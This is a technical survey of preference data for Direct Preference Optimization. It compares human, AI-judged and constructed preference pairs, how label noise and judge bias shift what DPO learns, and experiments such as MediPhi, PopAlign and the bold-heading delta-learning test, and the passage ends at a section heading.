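# Synthetic and Human Preference Data for Direct Preference Optimization: Signal Quality, Bias and Validation

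## Preference pairs, DPO and the sources of a label

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) adjusts a language model using comparisons between answers. A model that has learned to predict text and follow instructions can usually give many different answers to the same request, and its developers want some kinds of answer to come up more often than others. That preference is hard to write as a formula, but it is much easier to say which of two answers is better, so developers collect preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training on thousands of these pairs shifts the model towards answers like the chosen ones.

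Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed DPO as a simpler form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers use preference pairs to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the language model's answers. DPO leaves out the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. The 2023 paper assumed that the labels came from people who chose between two answers sampled from the model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook revised in November 2026, observes that most of the popular datasets for DPO and similar methods are now synthetic, with a strong model rating the answers of other models. The computation is the same for human and synthetic labels, so it is easy to forget that they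 record different things.

### One pair, four possible histories

A preference pair might start with the prompt "How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?" Answer A gives a number of days and adds a sentence about cooling the rice quickly. Answer B gives the same number in its fourth sentence, after remarks on types of rice and storage boxes. The training file marks A as chosen and B as rejected. At least four different processes could have produced that label.

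A developer may construct a pair by taking A from a model and then asking for a worse version that is longer and makes the number harder to find. The label then comes from how the answers were produced, without anyone comparing them. Lambert describes a variant that needs no deliberately bad answer. A model writes a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, and then another poem without that condition. The training pair includes the condition in the prompt and uses the constrained poem as the chosen answer. A program can check whether each sentence starts with g. However, Lambert remarks in passing that the unconstrained poem was also weaker, so even this simple pair contains an unintended difference.

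The developer may instead have created an AI-labelled pair by sampling both answers in the ordinary way and asking another model to judge which was better. UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, roughly follows this method. A model scores several answers to each prompt, and each pair combines the top-scoring answer with a randomly drawn lower-scoring one. Data are "on-policy" when the answers come from the model being trained. Lambert notes that practitioners also use the term loosely for answers from closely related models.

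A label can also come from a side-by-side comparison, in which a person reads both answers and picks one. In *ATune* (2026), a study of automatic photo retouching, 157 raters compared two edits of the same photograph. As is usual, the edits appeared in random order and raters could answer "About the same", which they did 9.8% of the time. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers one answer. Lambert mentions that early work at the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale, but that training reduced each rating to a single bit recording which answer was preferred.

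In the remaining history, each user saw only one answer. A company sent A to a random half of the users who asked about rice and B to the other half, then counted how many in each group asked the same question again within a minute. Fewer did so after A, so A became the chosen answer. This is an A/B test in the sense used by Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020) in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, a randomised controlled experiment on users with the same statistical roots as a clinical trial. *The Upworthy Research Archive* contains thousands of real A/B tests from a news website. Editors wrote several headlines for an article, and the site showed each reader one at random and logged whether the reader clicked.

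### Two procedures called "A/B"

Language model researchers often write "A/B test" when they mean a side-by-side comparison. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), a paper on turning charts into code, has a section on "A/B Testing" in which three annotators choose which of two charts is closer to the original. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses the term for a comparison in which a prospective buyer reads two descriptions of the same property listing and says which makes the listing more interesting. Neither study randomly assigned people to different versions and counted what they did, as an A/B test normally would.

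A side-by-side comparison gives the share of raters who chose A over B, such as 70%. The rice experiment instead gives two rates from two separate groups of users. For example, 12% might repeat the question after A and 15% after B. These rates don't show what share of people prefer A. To get a label from them, somebody must decide which behaviour counts and how large a difference is enough. Kohavi and colleagues report that Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft compute over 1,000 metrics for each experiment and that it is usually easy to find one that improves, so they recommend agreeing on a single overall criterion or a small set of key metrics.

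A/B tests also give some idea of how often designers guess wrong. Kohavi and colleagues report that about two-thirds of experiments at the three companies showed that a promising idea had failed to improve its target metric. For search engines, the failure rate was 80 to 90%. These rates can't be used as error rates for preference pairs, because a feature that changes nothing is different from an answer that people like less. But a developer who constructs a preference pair makes the same kind of guess, and the construction process doesn't test it.

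The two procedures reflect an older distinction between stated preferences, which are what people say they want or what a model says on their behalf, and revealed preferences, which are what they do. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) measured both in the same young adults. Participants divided ten coins among types of content according to what they wanted to see more of, and also spent one minute with a mock feed of eight posts. The study counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news after giving that category one coin or none. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the clicks of 698 news readers with the categories they had listed. For 77% of readers, the list included the category they clicked most, but the lists missed much of the rest of what readers clicked.

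Under this division, a rater's side-by-side choice is a stated preference, an AI judge's verdict is a stated preference by proxy, and an A/B test records revealed preference. A constructed pair records neither kind of preference. Revealed preference is not necessarily more accurate than stated preference, since a reader can click on a headline and regret it. Lambert cites development economists who object that revealed preference conflates what a person chose with what that person thinks is better.

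### From a label to a change in the model

The link between labels and scores in DPO is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons that also serves to rate sports teams. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, the reward, and that the probability of answer y₁ beating answer y₂ on prompt x is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

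Here r(x, y) is the reward of answer y to prompt x, ≻ means "beats", and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. The probability that y₁ wins depends only on the gap between the two rewards. It is 50% for a gap of zero, 70% for a gap of 0.85 and 90% for a gap of 2.2. Conversely, if a share p of the labels favours y₁, the gap that fits them is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).

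RLHF looks for a language model that earns high reward without moving far from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage of training. A constant β sets the price of moving away. The solution to that problem has a known form: the best model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e to the power r/β, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for the reward. The reward of an answer is then β times the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become, plus a term from the rescaling. That last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it disappears from the gap. Putting the gap into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

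$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\,\big(c(y_w) - c(y_l)\big), \qquad c(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\,|\,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,|\,x)}$$

Here y_w is the chosen answer (the winner) and y_l is the rejected one (the loser). π_θ is the probability of an answer under the model being trained, which has parameters θ, and π_ref is its probability under the reference model. The fraction is the factor by which an answer's probability has changed since training began, and c(y) is the logarithm of that factor. The margin m measures how far the model has shifted towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, and 𝔼 is the average over all pairs in the dataset.

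At the start of training the two models are the same, so c is zero for both answers and the margin is zero. A gradient step then moves the parameters in the direction that raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected answer. Each pair's weight in the gradient depends on its margin. The weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 when the margin is 2, and 0.88 when the margin is −2. Pairs that the model ranks against their label therefore get the most weight, and some of these will be mislabeled.

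A single pair pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, and Lambert reports that both probabilities often fall, the rejected answer's further. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to answers that appear in no pair. It is not well known how much this matters in practice.

β decides how far a given preference carries. If 70% of labels favour A and β is 0.1, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of A against B by (7/3)¹⁰, or roughly 4,800. Modest majorities can produce large changes in behaviour, and so can modest errors.

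The formula does not record why the chosen answer won. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, similarly describes the Bradley-Terry reward as standing for whatever aspects of the answer the annotator or feedback system used, on the examples it covered. Answer A is shorter than B, puts the number first and does not mention storage boxes. Preferring any of these features would lower the loss on this pair. If shortness separates chosen from rejected answers across the whole dataset, the model can learn only to be short, and this surface feature is then a shortcut. According to the textbook, when every rejected answer is obviously bad, the data may teach coarse preferences about format or refusal without teaching subtle truthfulness. The risk is clearest with constructed pairs, because with enough of them DPO learns whatever separates the two ways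 of writing.

There is evidence that trained models pick up such features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that certain surface features of answers had an average correlation of +0.36 with the verdicts of trained preference models, but −0.12 with human verdicts. The study traced the discrepancy to imbalances between the chosen and rejected answers in the training data. It examined separate preference models, but DPO is probably susceptible too, because it fits its implicit reward to the same kind of label with the same kind of loss.

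### Noise and bias

Label noise means the wrong answer is sometimes labeled "chosen" at random, while label bias means the errors tend to favor one kind of answer.

Suppose that 70% of people prefer A to B. The 30% who prefer B have different tastes, which the Bradley-Terry model allows for, so their labels are not errors. With correct labels, the fitted reward gap is log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) models noise as random label flips, which could come from misclicks or inattention. If 20% of labels flip, A is labelled the winner when someone prefers A and the label is unchanged, or prefers B and the label flips. The probability of this is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, so the gap shrinks to log(0.62/0.38), about 0.49. The model learns a weaker preference with the right sign, as it would for any flip rate below one half.

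A judge biased towards length, by contrast, might pick as a randomly chosen person would on 60% of pairs and take the longer answer on the other 40%. A is the shorter answer, so it can win only on the 60%, and wins 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 of the time. The fitted gap is now negative, at log(0.42/0.58), or about −0.32, so training pushes towards the answer that most people like less. When the more popular answer is the longer one, the same bias makes the fitted gap too large.

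| How the labels arise | Popular answer is shorter: wins (fitted gap) | Popular answer is longer: wins (fitted gap) | Labels for the popular answer, equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no errors | 70% (0.85) | 70% (0.85) | 70% |
| People, 20% of labels flipped at random | 62% (0.49) | 62% (0.49) | 62% |
| Judge that takes the longer answer on 40% of pairs | 42% (−0.32) | 82% (1.52) | 62% |

The last column shows that the noisy labels and the biased labels agree with the majority equally often in a dataset where the popular answer is the shorter one half of the time. The agreement rate, the figure most often cited in support of an AI judge, is therefore the same for both. Distinguishing them requires splitting the pairs by length, or by whatever other feature is suspected of causing the bias.

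More data helps with random flips but not with a biased judge. The standard error on the biased judge's 42% falls from about five percentage points with 100 labels to half a point with 10,000, which only makes the wrong sign more certain. Under random flips, extra labels confirm the right sign, though plain DPO settles on 0.49 instead of 0.85. Chowdhury and colleagues constructed a loss that corrects this distortion when the flip rate ε is known. Their bound on the remaining error is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), or 1.67 at 20% flips, but still shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. By that bound, offsetting 20% flips takes about 2.8 times as many pairs.

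Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared random and feature-dependent label flips in simulations where the true preference is a known direction in feature space. They flipped 10 to 40% of the labels and measured the angle between the true direction and the one DPO learned. The angle averaged 0.383 radians (about 22 degrees) when the flips were random and 0.591 radians (about 34 degrees) when they followed a feature unrelated to the true preference. With every flip undone, it was about 9 degrees. Chowdhury and colleagues' correction, which uses only an overall flip rate, reduced the total error in both settings but did not change the angles. The best method in the comparison, Luo and colleagues' own, still had an angle of 0.566 radians (about 32 degrees) under the feature-dependent flips.

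Random noise also does harm, at least at realistic dataset sizes. In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped some of the labels on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and trained a small language model on them with DPO. They then used a reward model to compare its answers with those of the same model trained on unflipped labels. The win rate, where 50% means equal quality, was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%.

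The noise rate of real labels is harder to establish. In *ATune*, a single rater matched the majority of the other raters on 67.3% of photograph pairs, but some of that disagreement surely reflects taste. *PLC-DPO* (2026) found that an independent reward model's rankings conflicted with 22.9% of the labels in a sample of 8,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Nobody knows whether the label or the reward model was right in each case, or whether the disagreements are systematic. Still, 20% is not an unreasonably high flip rate to assume.

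Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic preference data is "low-noise and high-bias". *ABC-Align* (2026) makes similar assumptions in a simulation, where human labels follow the true reward plus random error, while AI labels follow a reward that points in a slightly wrong direction, with no random error added. The rule seems a reasonable starting point for AI-labelled pairs, because AI judges are known to favour length and their own style. But it understates the bias in human data. Lambert's textbook itself lists biases that human raters introduce, including preferences for flattery, long answers and certain formatting.

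In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) calculate how a small bias in human labels would affect a model trained on them. In their example, a fifth of all labels come from raters under strain, which makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to pick the more consoling of two answers. The overall share of labels favoring the consoling answer rises from 0.50 to 0.53, and the reward gap shifts by 0.12. With β at 0.1, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of the consoling answer by 3.3. Hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift, and it adds less information than the headcount suggests. With clusters of 200 raters and a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. All of these inputs are illustrative and the paper presents the effect of strain as a hypothesis,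 but the arithmetic holds for any cause that pushes many raters the same way.

We therefore learn little about a label from knowing that a human gave it. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train the same 13-billion-parameter model separately on 14 datasets. The model's safety score was 91.8 before this training. It rose to 93.1 after training on HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons collected with helpfulness and harmlessness in mind, and fell to 58.1 after training on the 2024 set of votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where volunteers compare models. The two datasets differ in their prompts, answers and size as well as their raters, so the raters may not explain the whole difference in safety, but Ivison and colleagues suspect that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers.

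For any pair, it is more useful to ask who observed what when the label was produced. A prompt may have fixed the rice pair's label in advance, without anyone observing anything. A model or a paid rater may have read both texts. Or a server may have counted repeated questions from two groups of users, none of whom knew that another answer existed.

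## Rejected answers written to order by a model

A model can generate preference pairs at scale by writing worse versions of good answers. *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (Corbeil, Dada and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train MediPhi, a family of small Microsoft language models for clinical text such as discharge summaries and radiology reports.

Real clinical records are sensitive and hard to license, so Corbeil and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate 2.5 million synthetic examples. Each has an instruction, an input document and an output. The examples cover 14 kinds of task, including summarising notes and expanding abbreviations. MediPhi first went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given outputs. DPO then used 130,852 of the best examples, with each example's existing output as the chosen answer.

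For each rejected answer, GPT-4o received the whole example and one of twelve error types, picked at random. Five types concern content: factual inaccuracy, logical flaws, misinterpretation, simplistic reasoning and partial correctness. Four concern length, detail or clarity: over-verbosity, brevity, unbalanced detail and ambiguity. The other three are stylistic issues, spelling errors and grammatical errors. GPT-4o was instructed to write a response "marginally worse than the good output" that would still seem reasonable at first glance. The paper describes no check that the rejected outputs contained the requested flaw, or that a clinician would have preferred the originals.

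The DPO stage had a small effect. On a benchmark of twelve clinical datasets, it raised MediPhi's average score from 43.0 to 43.4, with gains on eight datasets and losses on two. One of the losses was on finding the erroneous sentence in a clinical note (35.0 to 34.4), where pairs with planted errors might have been expected to help. When Corbeil and colleagues put the general-purpose model Phi-3.5 mini through the same two stages, DPO left its average at 42.2. DPO accounts for only 0.4 of the 6.9 points by which the finished MediPhi beats the original Phi-3.5 mini (36.5), a difference the abstract reports as a gain of 18.9%.

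This is weak evidence in either direction. MediPhi had probably seen most of the chosen answers during supervised training, so DPO added little except the contrast with the flawed versions. Several of the benchmark's datasets also score answers by word overlap with a reference text, and many of the twelve flaws would barely change that score.

### Other ways to ask for a worse answer

The method does not need an existing good answer. In RLCD (Yang and colleagues, 2023), a model answers the same question twice, once after a prefix that describes a good answer and once after a prefix that describes a bad one. *PopAlign* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reused these prefixes and added two more kinds of contrasting prompt. GPT-4 and PairRM, a reward model that compares answers directly, then judged which answer was better in a random sample of 200.

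| Kind of prompt | What the model receives before it writes the rejected answer | GPT-4 prefers the chosen answer | PairRM prefers the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix, as in RLCD | The words "(bad response)" or "(unhelpful, harmful)" | 75.5% | 56.5% |
| Demonstrations | Three questions with poor answers | 76.5% | 65.5% |
| Reasoning first | A request to consider what makes a response bad, and then to write one | 91.5% | 85.5% |

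Random guessing would score 50%, so PairRM barely distinguished between the two answers in the prefix pairs. GPT-4 could also rate a pair as a tie, so the remaining quarter of its verdicts on those pairs did not all favor the rejected answer.

*Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Feng, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) obtained rejected answers by giving GPT-3.5 a question with its reference answer and a one-line request for a "not helpful" response. When the question was when Virgin Australia started operating, the chosen answer gives the date, 31 August 2000, and adds that the airline flew as Virgin Blue with two aircraft on one route. The rejected answer is that Virgin Australia "definitely exists" and has airplanes that fly to different places.

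Training on such pairs gave mixed results. Feng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare each trained model's answers with the reference answers. GPT2-XL, an old and small model, won 38.3% of these comparisons after DPO, against 47.1% after the same amount of further ordinary training. The larger OpenLlama-3B won 55.5% after DPO and 52.2% after ordinary training. DPO was only a baseline for the paper's own method, so it may not have been tuned much. But Feng and colleagues plausibly suggest that one irrelevant answer gives a model little indication of what to do better.

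Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-ToolKit*, trained a separate model to write the rejected answers. They wanted a safer assistant for images and text that writes out a series of checks, called a trace, before it answers. The checks cover what the image shows, what the user seems to want and whether to refuse. Gemini 3.0 Pro introduced one of five flaws into each of 3,000 traces. It left out a necessary check, chose an unsuitable one, did something other than what the check's name described, invented content, or broke the logic between one check and the next. Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on the flawed traces and sampled from it for the rejected answers in 18,654 pairs.

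The reported gains are much larger than MediPhi's. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the judge and measured the share of answers that earned the top score, averaged over five safety benchmarks. For their smaller assistant, the DPO stage raised this share from 65.9% to 70.8% for safety and from 50.4% to 58.0% for helpfulness. For the larger one, it raised the share from 73.2% to 77.0% for safety and from 61.6% to 73.2% for helpfulness.

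However, the DPO stage also introduced about three times as many well-made traces as the supervised stage, and *SaFeR-ToolKit* did not compare DPO with further supervised training on those traces. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison on general prompts, using AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's. The starting model scored 12.7. Supervised training on good answers brought it to 35.8. DPO with the same good answers as the chosen side, and the model's own current answers as the rejected side, brought it to 37.6. Much of the gain in *SaFeR-ToolKit* may therefore have come from the good traces, and relatively little from the planted flaws.

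### What the designer assumes

The labels on all these pairs reflect the designer's beliefs about answers, and the designer had to make several decisions to produce the labels.

The list of flaws is the most visible of these decisions. If MediPhi's twelve types were sampled uniformly, spelling errors and factual inaccuracies each account for about 10,900 pairs, although a wrong dose is more likely to harm a patient than a typing error. The list also includes both over-verbosity and brevity, which works only if the original output is about the right length.

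The wording of the request also matters. "Marginally worse", "not helpful" and "bad response" mean different things, and the designer has to guess which wording will produce the kind of failure users actually encounter.

When a prompt asks only for a bad answer, the model chooses the flaw. The reasoning-first prompts in *PopAlign* show this because the model writes a plan before it answers. Asked for a bad explanation of why the coastline of the UK is an emergent characteristic, it planned to be superficial and to use academic-sounding language that explains nothing. It could equally have planned an answer that was false, rude or incomplete. When the prompt included demonstrations, the rejected answers took on their tone. The sample bad answer about stress was curt ("It's all in your head"), and a user who wanted to form a habit of drawing daily was told "Just do it". Wang and colleagues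 observe that prefixes and demonstrations both tend to limit the contrast between chosen and rejected answers to the pattern the designer supplied.

Wang and colleagues also print some pairs that were not hand-picked, and these suggest that the model follows the request only loosely. One instruction was to name the currency of Comoros. The chosen answer is "Currency: Comorian Franc (KMF)", and the rejected answer is a paragraph that names the same currency and adds its exchange rate against the euro. Another question was whether a frogman breathes underwater using an oxygen tank. The chosen answer gives lengthy reasoning before agreeing, and the rejected answer is "yes". The two answers in each pair have the same substance, and the chosen answer is shorter only in the first pair.

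At least one printed preference label looks wrong. The instruction was to write a short *incorrect* summary of a news item about a badminton champion's death. The model's plan for a good answer required accuracy, so it wrote a correct summary, which became the chosen answer even though it failed the instruction. The rejected summary added an unsupported claim about media coverage, so it was closer to what the user wanted. This pair came from the reasoning-first prompts, which had the highest agreement rates.

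Readers may not mind a flaw even when the generator produces exactly the one the designer intended. Human raters often favour longer answers, so they might well prefer some of MediPhi's over-verbose outputs to the answers labelled as better. The designer may be right to overrule them, since a busy doctor has reason to want short notes, but nobody has measured this. A criterion test checks only whether the rejected answer has the intended flaw, so it can't show whether the flaw matters to anyone.

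### What DPO learns from the two kinds of label

It is possible to work out exactly what these labels teach in an idealised case. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the chosen answers come from a probability distribution p_w and the rejected answers come independently from another distribution, p_l. Take any two answers a and b. The dataset contains the pair with a as the winner in proportion to p_w(a) × p_l(b), and with b as the winner in proportion to p_w(b) × p_l(a). The odds that the label favours a are therefore

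$$\frac{p_w(a)\,p_l(b)}{p_w(b)\,p_l(a)} = \frac{p_w(a)/p_l(a)}{p_w(b)/p_l(b)}$$

The DPO loss is smallest when the margin between two answers equals the logarithm of these odds. In the notation introduced earlier, where c(y) is the logarithm of the factor by which an answer's probability has changed, this means

$$\beta\,\big(c(a) - c(b)\big) = \log\frac{p_w(a)}{p_l(a)} - \log\frac{p_w(b)}{p_l(b)}$$

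One solution satisfies this condition for every two answers at once: β c(y) equals log(p_w(y)/p_l(y)) plus a constant. Solving for the trained model's probabilities gives the result that Pan and colleagues prove without assuming the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\,|\,x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,|\,x)\left(\frac{p_w(y\,|\,x)}{p_l(y\,|\,x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The implicit reward of an answer is thus the logarithm of the ratio of how often the construction process labels it chosen to how often it labels it rejected, and it does not depend on any reader's opinion.

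If a model samples answers a and b and a person picks the better one, the optimal margin is the log-odds of the human choice, as the Bradley-Terry formula implies. How often the model produces a or b affects only the precision of the estimated odds. With constructed pairs, by contrast, these frequencies alone determine the optimal margin.

A small formatting difference between chosen and rejected answers can have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose that 60% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected answers contain a bold heading, and that the two sets are otherwise alike. The odds ratio is (0.6/0.4)/(0.4/0.6), or 2.25. Among pairs in which only one answer has a heading, that answer is the chosen one 69% of the time, so DPO receives the same signal as if 69% of readers had preferred headings. With β at 0.1, the value used for both MediPhi and *SaFeR-ToolKit*, the optimum multiplies the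 odds of a heading by 2.25¹⁰, or about 3,300. A model that used headings in 1% of its answers would then use them in 97%. If readers were indifferent to headings, human labels would split evenly on those pairs and the model would use headings as often as before.

Real training stops well short of this optimum. MediPhi's DPO stage made a single pass through the data, with roughly 1,000 updates at a low learning rate, and the gradient from each pair shrinks as its margin grows. All prompts also share the same parameters, so the model can't freely adjust its answers to one prompt without affecting others. The factor of 3,300 is best read as an indication of the direction and strength of the training signal.

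The formula can fail to give a target for individual answers. A typical dataset contains only one or a few pairs for each prompt, and an answer that appears only on the chosen side has an infinite ratio. The loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so how far the model moves depends largely on how long it is trained.

### Why small edits help

The derivation assumed that the rejected answer is a fresh sample. It is useful to break this assumption by making the rejected answer an edited copy of the chosen one.

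A language model computes the log-probability of an answer by adding up a term for each token, given the tokens before it. If a chosen answer says that cooked rice keeps for a certain number of days, and the rejected copy changes "days" to "weeks", the two texts are identical up to that word, so their terms cancel in the margin. The words after the edit match but follow slightly different text, so their terms cancel only approximately. Length, tone and formatting are the same in both answers and can't separate chosen from rejected. Nearly all of the signal comes from the choice between "days" and "weeks".

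The Virgin Australia pair is at the other extreme. The chosen answer has a date, an aircraft count and a former name, while the rejected one has no figures, a casual tone and the word "definitely". A model trained on such pairs could learn any of these differences as a shortcut. MediPhi's pairs are probably in between, because GPT-4o is told to make the output slightly worse but rewrites all of it, and may change more than the requested flaw.

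In *SaFeR-ToolKit*, the model that writes the rejected traces receives only the image and the question, so its traces are fresh samples, much as the formula assumes, rather than edits of the chosen ones. Gemini wrote the chosen traces and a far smaller model wrote the rejected ones. The labels therefore also reflect which model wrote each trace, so DPO may learn some of Gemini's style from these pairs.

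A small edit removes accidental differences between the answers, but it can't correct a mistaken belief about what readers want. It also limits the signal to a few words. Pan and colleagues point out that DPO has little to learn from when the chosen and rejected distributions are nearly the same.

### The case for made-to-order flaws

For some flaws, it hardly matters that nobody compared the answers. If a model replaces a correct dose with a wrong one, the new answer is worse regardless of what raters would say, and raters without medical training might not notice the change. The designer also knows what should be wrong with each rejected answer and can decide how many pairs to devote to each flaw. Each pair takes one model call, whereas most projects could not afford to pay clinicians to read 130,852 pairs.

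The method can also cover failures that sampling rarely produces. If a model makes a dangerous mistake in one answer out of 1,000, only about one in 500 pairs of sampled answers will contain it, or some 260 pairs in a dataset as large as MediPhi's. Making the mistake one of twelve flaws on a list would produce about 10,900 such pairs. The method is well suited to skipped safety checks in an assistant's reasoning, and Xu and colleagues use it in roughly this way.

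Some evidence suggests that pairs built without a judge can compete with judged ones. Wang and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on prompts from UltraFeedback. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 11.8 before training, 15.8 after DPO on the dataset's original AI labels, and 19.0 after DPO on the full set of PopAlign pairs. The comparison favours PopAlign somewhat, since its dataset had six pairs for each prompt, a 34-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers, and three of the six pairs relied on different models or revised answers instead of contrasting prompts. But training on pairs made with the RLCD prefixes alone still gave a score of 16.9, slightly better than the original labels.

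The same prefixes worked less well in a second experiment, where they contrasted "(helpful, harmless)" with "(unhelpful, harmful)". Wang and colleagues used a GPT judge to compare each model with the PopAlign model. Training on the prefix pairs raised the win rate from 36.0% to 47.2% on prompts about helpfulness, but lowered it from 48.4% to 35.9% on potentially harmful prompts, even though the rejected answers came from a request for harmful text. Training on such pairs therefore doesn't necessarily teach a model to avoid the flaw named in the prompt.

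### Where the flaws miss

Generated flaws are often cruder than real ones. A capable assistant seldom tells a user that an airline definitely exists, so learning to avoid such answers does little to improve the ones it gives. Requesting marginal errors, as in MediPhi, is a sensible response to this problem, but the smaller the requested flaw, the more likely the rejected answer is just as good as the chosen one.

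A list of flaws also omits whatever its designer didn't think of. After supervised fine-tuning, MediPhi was worse at two tasks that call for lists. Its score fell from 28.8 to 26.9 for listing a patient's problems and from 41.7 to 35.0 for assigning diagnosis codes to discharge letters. Corbeil and colleagues suspect a bias in their synthetic examples, but none of the twelve error types targeted it. DPO then raised the code score to 37.2 and lowered the problem-list score to 26.0. If both answers in a pair share an unlisted flaw, it cancels out of the margin, just as a harmless shared feature would. Pan and colleagues show that, in idealised training, DPO doesn't change the probability of an answer that no pair could contain. Real models generalise from one answer to similar ones, though it is hard to say how far.

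The most technical objection is that the rejected text may be something the trained model would almost never write. The DPO loss depends on ratios of probabilities, not on their absolute size. Suppose a model gives a dismissive answer once in a billion responses, and training makes such answers 10,000 times rarer. With β at 0.1, this adds 0.92 to the margin and cuts the loss on a new pair roughly in half, but users won't notice any difference.

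Two results suggest that this matters in practice. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on their pairs, all written by other models, and its score on a ten-point benchmark rose from 8.0 to 8.2. The score of a model from the same family as the main generator rose from 6.0 to 6.6. They attribute Llama's smaller gain to the gap between the models, although Llama also had less room to improve. Pan and colleagues mixed in pairs whose rejected answers came from the model being trained. When these pairs made up 10% of the data and the chosen answers were good, the score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 34.5 to 39.4, but the score on a truthfulness test fell from 58.6 to 56.7.

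Xu and colleagues address the problem by building their spoiling model from the same base model as their smaller assistant, so its mistakes should resemble ones the assistant could make. Sampling rejected answers directly from the assistant would match its mistakes more closely, but the developer would not know in advance what is wrong with each answer, or whether it is flawed at all.

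## Pairs made from a stronger and a weaker model

A developer can also get a worse answer without asking for one, by sending the same prompt to a weaker model. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs this way from two models in the same family, such as the versions of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They labeled the larger model's answer as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected. No person or AI judge compared the answers, so these are constructed pairs that use model size as a proxy for quality.

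A model may be able to learn from the difference in quality between two answers (the "delta") even when it could write a better answer than either. In a first test of this hypothesis, Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback all answers by models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, kept the dataset's AI labels, and trained that Llama model on the rest. Before this training, the model averaged 57.8 over eight benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers lowered the average to 54.0, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 59.0.

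### The bold-heading experiment

For a more controlled test, Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer. This number isn't worth maximising in itself, but a program can count it. When a prompt asked for bolded sections, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. The same model then wrote training answers with a specified number of sections, and a program checked the counts.

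| Training | Sections in chosen answer | Sections in rejected answer | Average sections afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning on answers with two or three sections lowered the model's average section count towards those numbers, as one would expect from imitation. The rise to 24.6 after fine-tuning on nine-section answers is harder to explain. DPO with three-section answers chosen over two-section ones raised the average from 5.9 to 81.1, although no answer in those pairs had more than three sections. In a printed sample, the model put long runs of single words in bold. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, which is below the count in either training answer.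 Pairs with equal numbers of sections left the average almost unchanged, so the effect came from the difference in section count within each pair.

These pairs fit at least two rules: that three sections is the right number, and that more sections are better. The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin between the three-section and two-section responses grows, and no pair shows how many sections are too many. The model evidently learned something close to the second rule. A reader who prefers three sections to two would probably also prefer three to 81, but the dataset doesn't include that comparison.

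DPO can therefore push a model well beyond both responses in a pair, in whatever way the preferred one differs from the other. This is useful when the difference is better reasoning, but it gives absurd results when the difference is a proxy for quality, such as the number of headings.

### How two weak models can improve a stronger one

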